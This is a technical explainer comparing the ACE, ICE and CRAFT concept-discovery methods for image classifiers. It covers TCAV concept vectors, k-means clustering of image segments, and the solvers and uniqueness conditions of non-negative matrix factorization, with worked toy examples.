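# Discovering concepts in neural network activations with clustering and non-negative matrix factorization: ACE, ICE and CRAFT compared

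## Concepts as directions in a network's activations

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "police van". To compute the scores from the pixels, the network produces thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, and nobody assigns them a meaning during training. Concept-based explanation is an attempt to describe these activations in units that people may recognise, such as a wheel, a patch of fur or a stretch of asphalt. The more common kind of explanation is a heatmap, which marks the pixels that most influence a score but doesn't show what about them matters. For example, a bright patch over a dog's head could come from the ears, the fur or the outline.

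Three methods search for such concepts without anyone labelling them beforehand. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which cuts the images of one class into segments and clusters the segments whose activations are close together. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) proposed ICE, which factorizes the activations at every position of the image into a few non-negative parts. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) applies the same kind of factorization to image crops and repeats it at earlier layers for concepts that people still find hard to interpret.

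### From pixels to a feature map

All three papers work on convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input. At each position a filter multiplies the patch beneath it by the filter's weights, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. Most such networks then apply the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces a negative result with zero and leaves a positive one alone. In the notation of the survey *Recent Advances in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015), the value of channel k at position (i, j) is

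a(i, j, k) = max(w(k) · x(i, j) + b(k), 0)

where x(i, j) is the input patch centred at that position, and w(k) and b(k) are the weights and bias of filter k. Each filter produces one channel, a grid of values over the image. Because of the ReLU no value in the grid lies below zero, and the factorization in ICE and CRAFT depends on that.

The feature map is the whole stack of channels, so it holds one vector of channel values for each position in the grid. (Some papers use the term for the grid of a single channel.) Many of the experiments on ICE and CRAFT use ResNet-50, a network described in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). It takes in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, and its last convolutional stage outputs a grid of 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 channels. That makes 49 vectors of length 2,048, each describing roughly one region of the image.

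ResNet-50 then averages each channel over the 49 positions, a step called global average pooling, and passes the resulting 2,048 numbers to a final layer that computes 1,000 class scores. *Network In Network* (2013) introduced this pooling to replace bulkier layers prone to overfitting, and noted that it "sums out the spatial information". Suppose one channel responds to grass, and the grid has only four positions. If the grass is along the bottom of the photo, the channel's values are 0, 0, 4, 4; if it is along the top, they are 4, 4, 0, 0. The average is 2 in both cases, so a method can tell the two photos apart by this channel only if it works on the feature map rather than the pooled activations.

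To explain a network in terms of its activations, a researcher picks a layer and splits the network there. The part before the split is the encoder E, which turns an image x into activations. The part after it is the head H, which turns activations into class scores, so the whole classifier computes H(E(x)). (Papers use different letters for these parts. The CRAFT paper writes g for the encoder and h for the head, and a later paper by some of the same people swaps them.) The choice of layer affects how complicated H is. Zhang and colleagues prefer to split a network like ResNet-50 just before the pooling step, because then the head only averages, multiplies by fixed weights and adds a bias. This head is linear, so a given change in activations changes a class score by the same amount for every image. An earlier split leaves ReLU layers in H, so the effect of a change varies from image to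 image.

### A concept vector from labelled examples

A combination of channels may match a concept a person would name even when no single channel does. A concept vector, which the papers call a concept activation vector (CAV), is therefore a direction in activation space that represents one concept. In *Concept Embedding Analysis*, a review of more than thirty such methods, Schwalbe (2022) describes the general approach as finding a vector that is close, by some proximity measure, to the activations of examples of the concept.

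In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) made such vectors from examples chosen by people. To get a vector for "striped", an analyst collects photos of striped things and a set of random photos. The encoder turns both sets into activations. The analyst then trains a linear classifier, which places a flat boundary between the two sets, and takes the vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to the striped side.

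The procedure is easy to work through by hand with only two channels. Suppose two striped photos have the activations (4, 1) and (1, 4), and two random photos have (2, 0) and (0, 2). No threshold on either channel alone separates the two groups. On the first channel, for example, the striped photos have values of 4 and 1, and one of the random photos falls between them at 2. The sum of the channels does separate the groups, since it is 5 for each striped photo and 2 for each random one. The boundary is the line where the sum equals 3.5, and the concept vector points along (1, 1), so this toy network represents stripes with both channels together.

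Kim and colleagues flattened the feature map before training the classifier, so their concept vector at the last convolutional stage of ResNet-50 would have 100,352 entries, one for each channel at each position. These entries can also be negative. Later methods changed both of these properties.

The sets of examples can be small. For the class "dumbbell", the team collected 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine and found that the concept "arms" mattered more to the class than the other concepts they tried. They measured this with the TCAV score, the share of a class's images whose class score rises when their activations move slightly along the concept vector. The same method linked the class "apron" to a concept for women, although no one had trained the network to recognise gender.

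A linear classifier trained on any two sets of photos gives a vector perpendicular to its decision boundary, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and discarded concepts whose scores did not differ consistently from 0.5, the score expected of a meaningless direction. This removed, for instance, a vector for "dotted" that had scored high for zebras at one layer. The vector still depends on which random photos are used, which *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) lists as a weakness. It depends just as much on the example photos. When Kim and colleagues sorted photos of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, because the vector had picked up what the CEOs in the example photos tended to wear.

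The larger limit is that somebody has to think of the concept first. In the dumbbell case, an earlier visualisation of a dumbbell neuron had already hinted at the concept by showing an arm holding the weight. Without a hint, the analyst has to guess a concept, collect photos of it and test it, and a concept that nobody guesses stays untested however much the network depends on it. This was the main objection of Ghorbani and colleagues, who wrote that the space of concepts one might query is unlimited, or in some settings unclear, and that people may fail to choose the right ones.

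### What should count as a concept

Dropping the human labels removes that limit but makes the vectors harder to interpret. An analyst who collects photos of stripes knows that the resulting vector is supposed to mean "striped". When an algorithm finds a vector without labels, someone has to look at the associated images and decide what they have in common, if anything. They also have to decide what makes a set of image parts a concept.

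Ghorbani and colleagues conceded that "a precise definition of a concept is not easy" and instead listed three requirements as a starting point, without claiming the list was complete. A concept must be meaningful, so each example should make sense on its own (a segment showing a wheel does, but a single pixel does not) and different people should attach similar meanings to the concept. It must be coherent, so its examples should look alike and look different from examples of other concepts. It must also be important, which means its presence is necessary for predicting the class correctly.

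Meaningfulness and coherency depend on human judgment and can be tested by showing people pictures, while importance depends on the network. These criteria may not agree, and Ghorbani and colleagues allowed for the possibility that "things that are similar to the neural network are not similar to humans". Their definition of importance also refers only to correct predictions, so it leaves out concepts that cause errors. A concept that leads a classifier to call an orange a lemon is important in any ordinary sense, and a user would probably want to hear about it first.

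The definition of a concept has stayed loose. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, published four years after ACE, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) still counted it among the field's unsolved problems. They attributed the shortage of good measures for comparing methods to the lack of a formal definition.

### Extracting concepts, then scoring them

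In the same paper, Fel and colleagues describe ACE, ICE and CRAFT as two-step methods that first extract a set of concepts from the activations of one class and then score how much each concept matters to the prediction.

For the extraction, collect n samples and write their activations as the rows of a matrix A, with p values per row. What a sample is depends on the method: a segment of an image in ACE, a single position of the feature map in ICE, a crop in CRAFT. The user chooses a number of concepts k, and the method looks for two smaller matrices such that

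A ≈ U Vᵀ

The dictionary V has p rows and k columns, and each column is a concept vector. The coefficient matrix U has one row per sample and one column per concept, and its entries give the amount of each concept in each sample. The methods choose U and V to make the sum of the squared differences between A and U Vᵀ small, under different restrictions. ACE's clustering assigns each sample exactly one concept, with a coefficient of 1. ICE and CRAFT use non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which allows mixtures of concepts but no negative entries in U or V. The residual, R = A − U Vᵀ, is the part of A that the product does not reproduce.

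A concept can help reconstruct a network's activations without mattering to the class. Fel and colleagues give the example of grass in a photo of a St Bernard. Describing the activations may require a grass concept, but the network may not need it to recognise the dog. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are three channels, with concept vectors (2, 0, 1) for the dog's face and (0, 3, 0) for grass, and a photo has the activations (1, 6, 3). The best coefficients are 1 for the face and 2 for the grass, which give the reconstruction (2, 6, 1) and the residual (−1, 0, 2).

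Suppose the head computes the score for "St Bernard" by adding the first and third channels and ignoring the second. The original activations score 4, and the reconstruction scores 3. All 3 points come from the face, since the grass vector is zero on both channels that count. The remaining point comes from the residual, which neither concept explains. Yet keeping only the grass vector gives a squared error of 10, while keeping only the face vector gives 41. A separate step is therefore needed to score the concepts' importance, though even a perfect one could rank only the concepts that the extraction found.

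### Understanding a concept and depending on it

The class "basketball" is the standard example of the human question and the network question having different answers. When Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on Inception-V3, a widely used classifier, the players' jerseys had the highest importance score of any concept for basketball, above the ball itself. They looked through 50 training images of the class and found a jersey in 48 of them. That count explains how a network could come to rely on jerseys, but it doesn't prove that this one does. The only evidence for that is the importance score.

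If the score is right, an explanation that cites the jerseys describes the network correctly, even though a jersey is a poor reason to classify an image as basketball. Most people would find an explanation that cites the ball more sensible, but it would be false. People understand both concepts equally well, so asking them whether an explanation makes sense will not show which explanation is correct.

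Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, made this distinction for models that process language, and it applies equally to images. They call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it reflects how the model actually reaches its output. Researchers working on visual concepts usually say "interpretability" instead of "plausibility". A definition by Camburu, quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), adds that a faithful explanation need not contain the right argument for the task, as the jerseys illustrate.

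Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality, because anyone who needs the explanation doesn't understand the model well enough to check it. An experiment by Kim and colleagues supports their argument. They trained networks on pictures with captions written into them, which let them determine independently whether a network relied more on the picture or the caption. They then asked 50 online workers to judge this from heatmaps. The workers were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

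Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a convincing explanation and mistakes it for the model's reasoning. In this situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind, worse than one the judge cannot follow. In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues give the same warning about visual concepts and cite confirmation bias as the reason for a more careful importance score.

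Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation simplifies the model, so it is always possible to find an input on which the two differ. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather know how faithful an explanation is, for which models and on which inputs. That seems the right standard when a few dozen concept vectors represent 2,048 channels.

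## ACE: clustering image segments

Given a trained classifier and images of one class, ACE returns a list of concepts, each consisting of a set of image segments and an importance score. Ghorbani and colleagues applied it to an Inception-V3 network trained on ImageNet, for 100 of the dataset's 1,000 classes. They drew 50 random training images per class and found this sufficient, possibly because a class's concepts appear in many of its images. Estimating a concept's importance also takes few examples, about 10 to 20.

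### Cutting the images into segments

The first step divides each image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar-looking pixels. After looking at several algorithms, Ghorbani and colleagues chose SLIC, which is fast and groups nearby pixels by colour. SLIC has no information about objects, so the edge of a segment may not match the edge of an object such as a wheel. A network trained for semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a meaningful category, would often make better cuts, but such networks take more computation and most cannot segment an image at several resolutions. Ghorbani and colleagues accepted that some superpixels would be meaningless and that others would contain several things.

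ACE runs SLIC three times on each image, producing 15, 50 and 80 segments, because concepts come in different sizes. The coarse segments can contain whole objects, while the fine ones tend to contain parts or textures. ACE pools all of them, which gives up to 145 segments per image and 7,250 per class. The three sets overlap, so a given pixel normally belongs to three segments. For example, a van's wheel might be its own segment at the finest resolution and part of a segment showing half the van at the coarsest.

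### Clustering by activations

ACE then compares the segments by their activations, because comparing pixels directly would separate two wheels photographed in different light. The encoder E only accepts images of a fixed size, so ACE surrounds each segment with uniform grey, enlarges it to the full input size without preserving its proportions, and passes it through the network up to the layer mixed_8. The difference between two segments is the Euclidean distance between their activations at that layer.

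Earlier layers are better for matching colours and textures, and later layers are better for matching objects. Ghorbani and colleagues tried several layers and judged mixed_8 the best balance. Enlarging the segments probably helps ACE match them across differences in scale. In one case, ACE put two car windows in the same concept although one was twice as big as the other.

ACE groups the segments using k-means with 25 clusters. The algorithm starts with 25 initial centres and assigns each segment to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the mean of its assigned segments and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. This lowers the total squared distance between segments and their centres, but may not reach the lowest possible total.

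Suppose k-means groups five segments into two clusters, using two activation channels. Two segments show wheels and have the activations (8, 1) and (10, 1), and two show asphalt and have (1, 8) and (1, 10). The fifth shows a wheel with some road beneath it and has (6, 4). It is closer to the wheel segments, so k-means assigns it to their cluster, and the final centres are (8, 2) and (1, 9). The assignment doesn't record that the fifth segment also shows asphalt, which only shows up as a rise in the wheel centre's second value from 1 to 2.

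In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues criticize ACE for restricting each segment to one cluster. The overlapping resolutions ease this restriction slightly, since the same patch of road can join the asphalt cluster as part of a finer segment. But each segment still belongs to only one cluster, and a network may well respond to a wheel and the road together.

A cluster is a dense group of segments that the network represents similarly, but ACE sometimes returns several clusters that look like duplicates to people. For one class, it returned separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces, all with similarly high importance scores. Ghorbani and colleagues left open whether the network represents these surfaces differently or ACE should have merged them. The number of clusters also matters, because k-means returns as many as the user requests. Affinity propagation chooses the number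 itself and typically gave between 30 and 70 clusters, which the team then had to merge. They also tried DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions, but got the best results from k-means followed by a clean-up.

### What the clean-up discards

The clean-up first keeps the 40 segments nearest to each cluster's centre and drops the rest. Ghorbani and colleagues call this outlier removal. They reason that a segment far from the others is either meaningless or an example of a concept too rare to form its own cluster. In the example above, keeping the two nearest segments would retain the two wheels, which lie 1.0 and 2.2 from the centre, and remove the mixed segment, which lies about 2.8 away.

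However, ACE limits each cluster to a fixed number of segments, 40, instead of using a distance cutoff. With 7,250 segments in 25 clusters, the average cluster has 290 members, and ACE discards 250 of them. Most of these can hardly be outliers in the ordinary sense. ACE would discard 260 good examples from a tight cluster of 300 nearly identical stripe patterns, but none from a loose cluster of 40 unrelated scraps. It keeps at most 1,000 segments in total, so it discards at least 86% of a full pool.

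ACE then removes clusters that are too rare. With 50 images, it keeps a cluster if its segments come from more than 25 images, if it has more than 50 segments from at least 13 images, or if it has more than 100 segments. These sizes must refer to the cluster before trimming, since no cluster has more than 40 segments afterwards. The rules are meant to remove clusters such as the grass around a police van in a single photograph. The grass segments are similar enough to form a cluster, but they reveal little about police vans in general. Asphalt appears in almost every image of the class, so ACE keeps its cluster.

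This makes sense if the aim is to describe the typical image of a class, but it can hide a cue that the network uses only occasionally. Suppose 5 of the 50 images have a watermark that raises the class score. ACE would keep the watermark cluster only if it had more than 100 segments, an average of over 20 from each of the five images, and a small watermark would not produce that many. The importance score would not reveal the problem, because ACE computes it only for the clusters it keeps.

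ACE records only which cluster each segment it keeps belongs to. Zhang and colleagues point out that this loses the segment's distance from the cluster's centre, so a perfect example of a wheel and a doubtful one both count as wheels. They also object that ACE doesn't measure how much information the discarded segments contained. One can't add up its concepts to recover the network's prediction and see what is missing. This was a main reason ICE replaced the clustering of segments with matrix factorization.

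### The cluster centre is not the vector that ACE scores

Later papers often describe the cluster centres as ACE's concept vectors. In their 2023 framework for concept extraction, Fel and colleagues use them as the columns of the dictionary V. The centres are a natural choice because k-means is designed to reduce the error from replacing each segment's activations with its cluster centre. ACE itself doesn't reconstruct activations, and it scores concepts using a different vector.

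Ghorbani and colleagues write that the TCAV score measures what happens when activations move in the "general direction" of the concept's examples, and refer readers to Kim and colleagues for the details. ACE therefore finds the direction as Kim and colleagues do, by training a linear classifier, but uses the cluster's segments instead of photos that an analyst would collect.

The instructions for the *ACE* code are more explicit. Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues ask users to provide several folders of random images, preferably more than 20, against which the program computes the concept vectors. *ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, follows the same procedure, training 20 vectors for every cluster, each against a different random set, and averaging the resulting TCAV scores.

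A cluster's centre and the vector perpendicular to a linear classifier's boundary can point in very different directions. Suppose a cluster has two segments with activations (6, 3) and (6, 5), and two random images have activations (6, 0) and (6, 2). The cluster centre is (6, 4), which points mostly along the first channel. But the first channel is 6 in all four cases, so it doesn't distinguish the segments from the random images. A linear classifier puts its boundary where the second channel equals 2.5, and the vector perpendicular to that boundary is (0, 1).

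Suppose the head computes the class score as twice the first channel minus the second. Moving the activations along the trained vector, (0, 1), lowers the score for every image, so the TCAV score is 0. Moving them along the centre raises it for every image, by 12 − 4 = 8 for a full step, which would give a TCAV score of 1. The trained vector captures what distinguishes the cluster from other images, and the centre also includes what the cluster shares with them.

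*FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) replaced the classifier with a simpler calculation. It averages the activations of the concept examples, subtracts the average over the examples and random images together, and scales the result to length 1. In the example above, the overall average is (6, 2.5), so the difference is (0, 1.5) and the vector is again (0, 1). The vector therefore depends as much on the average being subtracted as on the centre of the concept examples.

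The two methods agree exactly here because the example is so simple. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that, in general, the two methods give the same direction if the activations of both sets follow normal distributions with equal spread in all directions, and if every sample helps determine the classifier's boundary. They call these assumptions strong. In practice the vectors were similar but not identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 on Inception-V3 (1 means the same direction). The new calculation was on average 46 times faster across the networks they could compare.

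Their experiments also showed that the trained vectors are unstable. When they kept the concept examples fixed and changed the random images, the classifier's vectors for Inception-V3 had an average similarity of only 0.34 to each other, against 0.80 for FastCAV. They attribute this to the classifier's training, which starts afresh each time and is itself partly random. These figures come from textures that people had labelled, not from ACE's segments. They still suggest that a single trained vector is a poor guide to a concept's direction, which is a good reason to average over many random sets.

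Schmalwasser and colleagues then used their vectors inside ACE. For the lionfish, a striped fish, stripes were an important concept with either method, and the TCAV scores for the most salient concepts were 0.78 with FastCAV and 0.73 with the classifier. The two methods also gave similar image patches, but this is less informative because ACE forms its clusters before it computes any concept vector. The comparison suggests that the ranking of concepts doesn't depend much on how one computes the vector, at least for the few classes they show. They also recommend at least 60 examples per concept, more than the 40 that ACE keeps.

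In a later comparison, Zhang and colleagues represent ACE by running k-means on the individual positions of feature maps, assuming that this gives vectors similar to those from clustering segments. A poor result for such a baseline is evidence against describing activations by their nearest cluster centre, but it is weaker evidence about ACE's importance scores, which come from trained vectors.

### Segments on a grey background

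Inception-V3 was trained on photographs, and a segment surrounded by grey doesn't look like one. The grey has a pixel value of 117.5, which the network receives as zero, but these zeros can still affect its activations. Suppose a filter detects vertical edges by subtracting each pixel from its left-hand neighbour, and a segment has the uniform value 0.6. Inside the segment the filter gives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. At the right-hand border it gives 0.6 − 0 = 0.6, so the network detects an edge that wasn't in the photo. Segments could then end up in the same cluster partly because their outlines are similar.

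Enlarging the segments can also change their proportions. A strip 100 pixels wide and 25 high becomes a square. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledged that their similarity measure works best with classifiers that are robust to changes in scale and aspect ratio. They thought the method worked fine in practice, citing results that include tests in which people recognised most of the concepts. Such tests show that the clusters look coherent, but can't establish whether the network processes a stretched segment as it would the same region in the original photo.

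The grey fill may also affect the scoring. The random folders in the code's instructions contain whole images, while the concept examples are segments on a grey background. A linear classifier could separate the two sets partly by the grey, and the concept vector would then point partly towards "grey background". Every concept would share this component, so it might distort the ranking less than the scores. None of these papers tests for this effect.

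Fel and colleagues made the general objection in the CRAFT paper that the fill can introduce artifacts and bias the explanation. They used rectangular crops instead, which need no filling and resemble the cropped images on which many networks train. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, kept irregular segments but avoided the fill. They passed a mask through the network's layers with the image and dropped activations that depend only on the hidden area. To preserve the shape of small parts such as a tyre, they applied the mask only after the first convolution, so a narrow band around each segment still influences the network.

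In a test with 41 people, participants matched a highlighted region to the right concept 70% of the time with this method and 43% with ACE. The difference can't be credited to the mask alone, because Grobrügge and colleagues also used a much better segmentation model and a different clustering algorithm. A third method, which works directly on feature maps and so also needs no fill, scored only 31%. Isolating the effect of the grey fill would require running ACE twice on the same segments, once with the fill and once with the mask, and comparing the clusters and their scores.

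## Non-negative matrix factorization and when its answer is unique

ICE and CRAFT replace ACE's clusters with non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), so a crop that shows a wheel on a road can count as partly wheel and partly road. NMF works on any table of non-negative numbers and is older than both methods. Paatero and Tapper introduced it in the 1990s, and *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization* (Lee and Seung, 1999) made it popular with an experiment on photographs of faces.

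For a matrix of activations A with no negative entries and a chosen number of concepts k, called the rank, NMF looks for the coefficients U and the dictionary V that

minimise ‖A − U Vᵀ‖² subject to U ≥ 0 and V ≥ 0

The squared double bars mean the sum of the squares of all entries, and the two conditions apply to every entry of U and V.

### Why the parts only add

Without those two conditions, the truncated singular value decomposition (SVD) gives the best answer. Its vectors and coefficients can be negative, so one vector can overshoot the activation on a channel and another can subtract the excess. NMF can only add concepts together, so if a sample is zero on some channel and the factorization is exact, every concept present in the sample must also be zero on that channel. This tends to confine each concept to channels that are active together.

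Lee and Seung showed this effect on 2,429 face images of 19 by 19 pixels, using three methods to learn 49 vectors each. A clustering method returned whole faces. Principal component analysis (PCA), which is an SVD after subtracting the average sample, returned what looked like distorted whole faces with positive and negative regions. NMF returned mouths, noses and other parts of the face in various positions. In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues expect a similar benefit for activations, arguing that the non-negativity constraint encourages both U and V to contain many zeros.

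However, the faces were a favourable case. Lee and Seung warned that NMF might not find parts in images of objects seen from extremely different viewpoints, or of objects with many moving parts, and they didn't claim that non-negativity is enough by itself. Photographs of an ImageNet class vary far more than the face images did. A network's later layers remove some of that variation, but not necessarily enough for NMF to find parts.

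### Three samples, three methods

To see how the methods differ, suppose a layer has three channels. The concept "wheel" activates the first and third, so its vector is v1 = (1, 0, 1), and the concept "road" activates the second and third, so its vector is v2 = (0, 1, 1). There are three crops. One shows only a wheel and has activations (2, 0, 2), one shows only road and has (0, 2, 2), and one shows both and has (2, 2, 4).

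Rank-2 NMF recovers v1 and v2 exactly. In all three samples the third channel is the sum of the first two, so the same must be true of any two concept vectors that fit the samples exactly. The wheel crop is zero on the second channel, so any concept it contains must also be zero there, which leaves only multiples of (1, 0, 1). By the same reasoning, the road crop contains only multiples of (0, 1, 1). The third crop is then 2 v1 + 2 v2.

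K-means with two centres must put two of the three samples in the same cluster. The samples happen to be equally far apart, so every pairing gives a total squared error of 4. A third centre reduces the error to 0, but that centre is the mixed crop itself, (2, 2, 4). The result is a separate cluster for "wheel and road", with nothing to show that it combines the other two.

The SVD also fits the samples exactly with two vectors. Up to scaling, these are a = (1, 1, 2), an average of wheel and road, and c = (1, −1, 0), the contrast between them.

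| Method | Vectors | Wheel crop (2, 0, 2) | Road crop (0, 2, 2) | Mixed crop (2, 2, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMF, rank 2 | v1 = (1, 0, 1), v2 = (0, 1, 1) | 2 v1 | 2 v2 | 2 v1 + 2 v2 |
| K-means, 3 centres | the three crops | first centre | second centre | third centre |
| SVD, rank 2 | a = (1, 1, 2), c = (1, −1, 0) | a + c | a − c | 2a |

In terms of the SVD's vectors, the road crop is "the average minus the contrast", which is correct, but few people would think of a road that way. All three methods reproduce the activations perfectly, so the head would give the same class scores in each case, and an analyst can't use the quality of the fit to choose among the descriptions.

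### How solvers find a factorization

NMF has no formula like the SVD's, so programs start from some non-negative U and V, often random, and improve them step by step. Lee and Seung (2000), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, proposed multiplying every entry by a correction factor:

U ← U ∘ (A V) / (U Vᵀ V)

V ← V ∘ (Aᵀ U) / (V Uᵀ U)

Here ∘ and / multiply and divide entry by entry. In the first rule, the numerator measures how strongly each concept vector matches the actual activations, and the denominator how strongly it matches the current reconstruction. If the reconstruction contains too little of a concept, the ratio exceeds 1 and the coefficient grows.

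The sample (2, 1, 3) equals 2 v1 + v2. With v1 and v2 fixed and both coefficients starting at 1, the reconstruction is (1, 1, 2). The sample's dot product with v1 is 2 + 3 = 5, and the reconstruction's is 1 + 2 = 3, so the first coefficient becomes 5/3, about 1.67. The second becomes 4/3, about 1.33. The squared error drops from 2 to 0.22. Another step gives 1.79 and 1.23, and further steps approach the correct values of 2 and 1.

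The rule only multiplies non-negative numbers, so no entry can become negative. Lee and Seung showed that the rule is ordinary gradient descent with a separate step size for each entry. They also proved that the error never rises. They constructed a simpler function that lies on or above the error everywhere and equals it at the current values, then showed that the update moves to the lowest point of that function.

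The other common approach is alternating non-negative least squares. It holds V fixed and finds the best non-negative coefficients for every sample, then holds U fixed and finds the best dictionary, and repeats. Each step is a convex problem, so a solver can't get stuck in a solution worse than the best one. For new images, CRAFT uses only the first step, keeping the dictionary fixed and finding the coefficients that best reproduce the new activations.

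The error is not convex in the coefficients and the dictionary together. For example, if one coefficient times one dictionary entry should equal an activation of 1, the pairs (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both give exactly 1, but the pair halfway between them, (1.25, 1.25), gives about 1.56. If the error were convex, it would be zero at the halfway pair too, because a convex function cannot rise between two of its minima.

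The result can therefore depend on where the solver starts. Suppose there are two samples, (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the user asks for one concept. If the concept vector starts at (1, 1), either solver moves it towards (1, 0), where only the second sample is unexplained and the error is 1. If it starts at (0, 1), the first sample gets a coefficient of 0 and has no influence on later updates, so the vector stays at (0, 1) with an error of 4.

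Lee and Seung described their results as locally optimal, but the second outcome is not, since tilting the vector slightly towards (1, 0) would let the solver reduce the error further. *Strong NP-Hardness of Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Vandaele, 2026) claims only that such algorithms reach, at best, stationary points, where the slope of the error gives no direction for improvement.

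A better solver is unlikely to remove the problem altogether. Vavasis (2007) proved in *On the complexity of nonnegative matrix factorization* that it is NP-hard to decide whether a matrix of rank k has an exact NMF with k concepts. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect, no algorithm can decide this for every matrix in time polynomial in the matrix's size.

The difficulty of finding an exact factorization depends on the number of concepts, k. In *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2011) gave an algorithm that runs in polynomial time for every fixed k, but the exponent increases with k. A later improvement reduced the exponent to the order of k squared, which is still several hundred for 25 concepts. For k = 2, an exact factorization always exists if the matrix has rank 2, and it is easy to find.

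Real activations rarely factor exactly, though, so users look for the best approximation. Vandaele proved that finding it is NP-hard even for two concepts. All of these results concern the worst case, and activations from a trained network may be much easier to factor than the matrices in the proofs. Still, a solver usually can't prove that no better dictionary exists, so users typically run it from many starting points and keep the result with the lowest error.

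### Two dictionaries with the same fit

Several dictionaries may reach the lowest error, so the error alone doesn't determine which concepts to report. Suppose the wheel and the road never appear separately. One crop shows mostly wheel with some road, 2 v1 + v2 = (2, 1, 3), and the other mostly road with some wheel, v1 + 2 v2 = (1, 2, 3). NMF of rank 2 can return v1 and v2 with no error. It can also return the two crops' vectors as the concepts, giving each crop a coefficient of 1 for its own vector and 0 for the other. This factorization also has no error and no negative entries.

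There are infinitely many other answers. As before, the third channel is the sum of the first two, so a vector's direction depends only on the share of the third channel that comes from the first. This share is 1 for v1, 0 for v2, and 2/3 and 1/3 for the two crops. A mixture of two vectors has a share between theirs, so any vector with a share of at least 2/3 can be combined with any vector with a share of at most 1/3 to produce both crops. One such pair is (3, 1, 4) and (1, 3, 4). In the earlier example, the crops had shares of 1 and 0, and non-negative vectors cannot have shares outside that range, so only v1 and v2 were possible.

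The choice of dictionary affects what an analyst concludes about the network. Suppose the head again computes the class score as twice the first channel minus the second. With the dictionary v1 and v2, the second concept lowers the score by 1 per unit. With the crops as the dictionary, the second concept is (1, 2, 3), which changes the score by 2 − 2 = 0 and so appears not to matter. Both statements are true of their respective vectors, and the analyst can't choose between the dictionaries by comparing the head's output on original and reconstructed activations, because both give the same reconstruction.

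Some of the freedom is harmless, because doubling a concept vector and halving its coefficients, or listing the concepts in another order, gives essentially the same concepts. *Theorems on Positive Data* (Laurberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2008) therefore calls an NMF unique if it is unique apart from scale and order. It also shows that when the rank of A equals k, any two exact answers are related by an invertible matrix Q. If the first answer has coefficients U and transposed dictionary Vᵀ, the second has U Q and Q⁻¹ Vᵀ. In the example, Q is the inverse of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Q contains negative entries, but both new factors are non-negative.

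The alternative answers can be far apart. Vavasis represents samples as points and concepts as the corners of a shape that must contain all the points and stay inside a boundary set by non-negativity. In one of his cases, the boundary is a square and the shape is a triangle, so there are three concepts. Two of the four points are the midpoints of the square's left and right sides, and the other two are inside the square, one above the other. Exactly two triangles fit. One has the square's left side as an edge and the midpoint of the right side as its third corner, and the other is its mirror image.

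An analyst who changed one of these solutions slightly would see the fit get worse and might conclude that it was the only one. Vavasis used such squares to represent "true" or "false", and so turned a hard logic problem into a factorization problem. *A universality theorem for nonnegative matrix factorizations* (2016) proves that the set of all factorizations of a single matrix can be arbitrarily complicated.

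### Samples that show a concept alone

The two toy data sets come from the same concepts, but only the first contains a wheel without road and road without a wheel. Donoho and Stodden (2003), in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, studied this question for images composed of parts that can take several positions. They proved that NMF recovers the true parts under three conditions:

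- Every image is a sum of parts with non-negative coefficients.
- Each part in each position has a pixel that no other part or position uses. They call this separability.
- The images include every combination of positions.

They tested this on 256 drawings of a swimmer with four limbs, each in one of four positions. Lee and Seung's program recovered all 16 combinations of limb and position. But the swimmer's torso was the same in every image, so the data contained no evidence of what a limb looks like without it, and traces of the torso appeared in several of the recovered limbs.

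For activations, the equivalent of separability is that each concept has a channel of its own. In both toy data sets, the wheel has the first channel and the road has the second. The second data set still has no unique answer because every sample contains both concepts, so giving each concept its own channel is not enough without suitable samples.

Suitable samples don't guarantee a unique answer either. Suppose that the true concepts are (2, 1, 3) and (1, 2, 3), and that each of the two crops shows one of them alone. NMF can still return v1 and v2, because both true concepts use every channel and can therefore be built from more extreme non-negative vectors. Laurberg and colleagues show that, when the rank of A equals k, uniqueness places a requirement on both matrices. For any two concepts, there must be a sample that contains the first without the second, at least to a very good approximation,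 and a channel that the first uses and the second doesn't. They also prove that the answer is unique if each concept appears alone in some sample and the zeros in the dictionary meet a slightly stronger condition than the one on channels.

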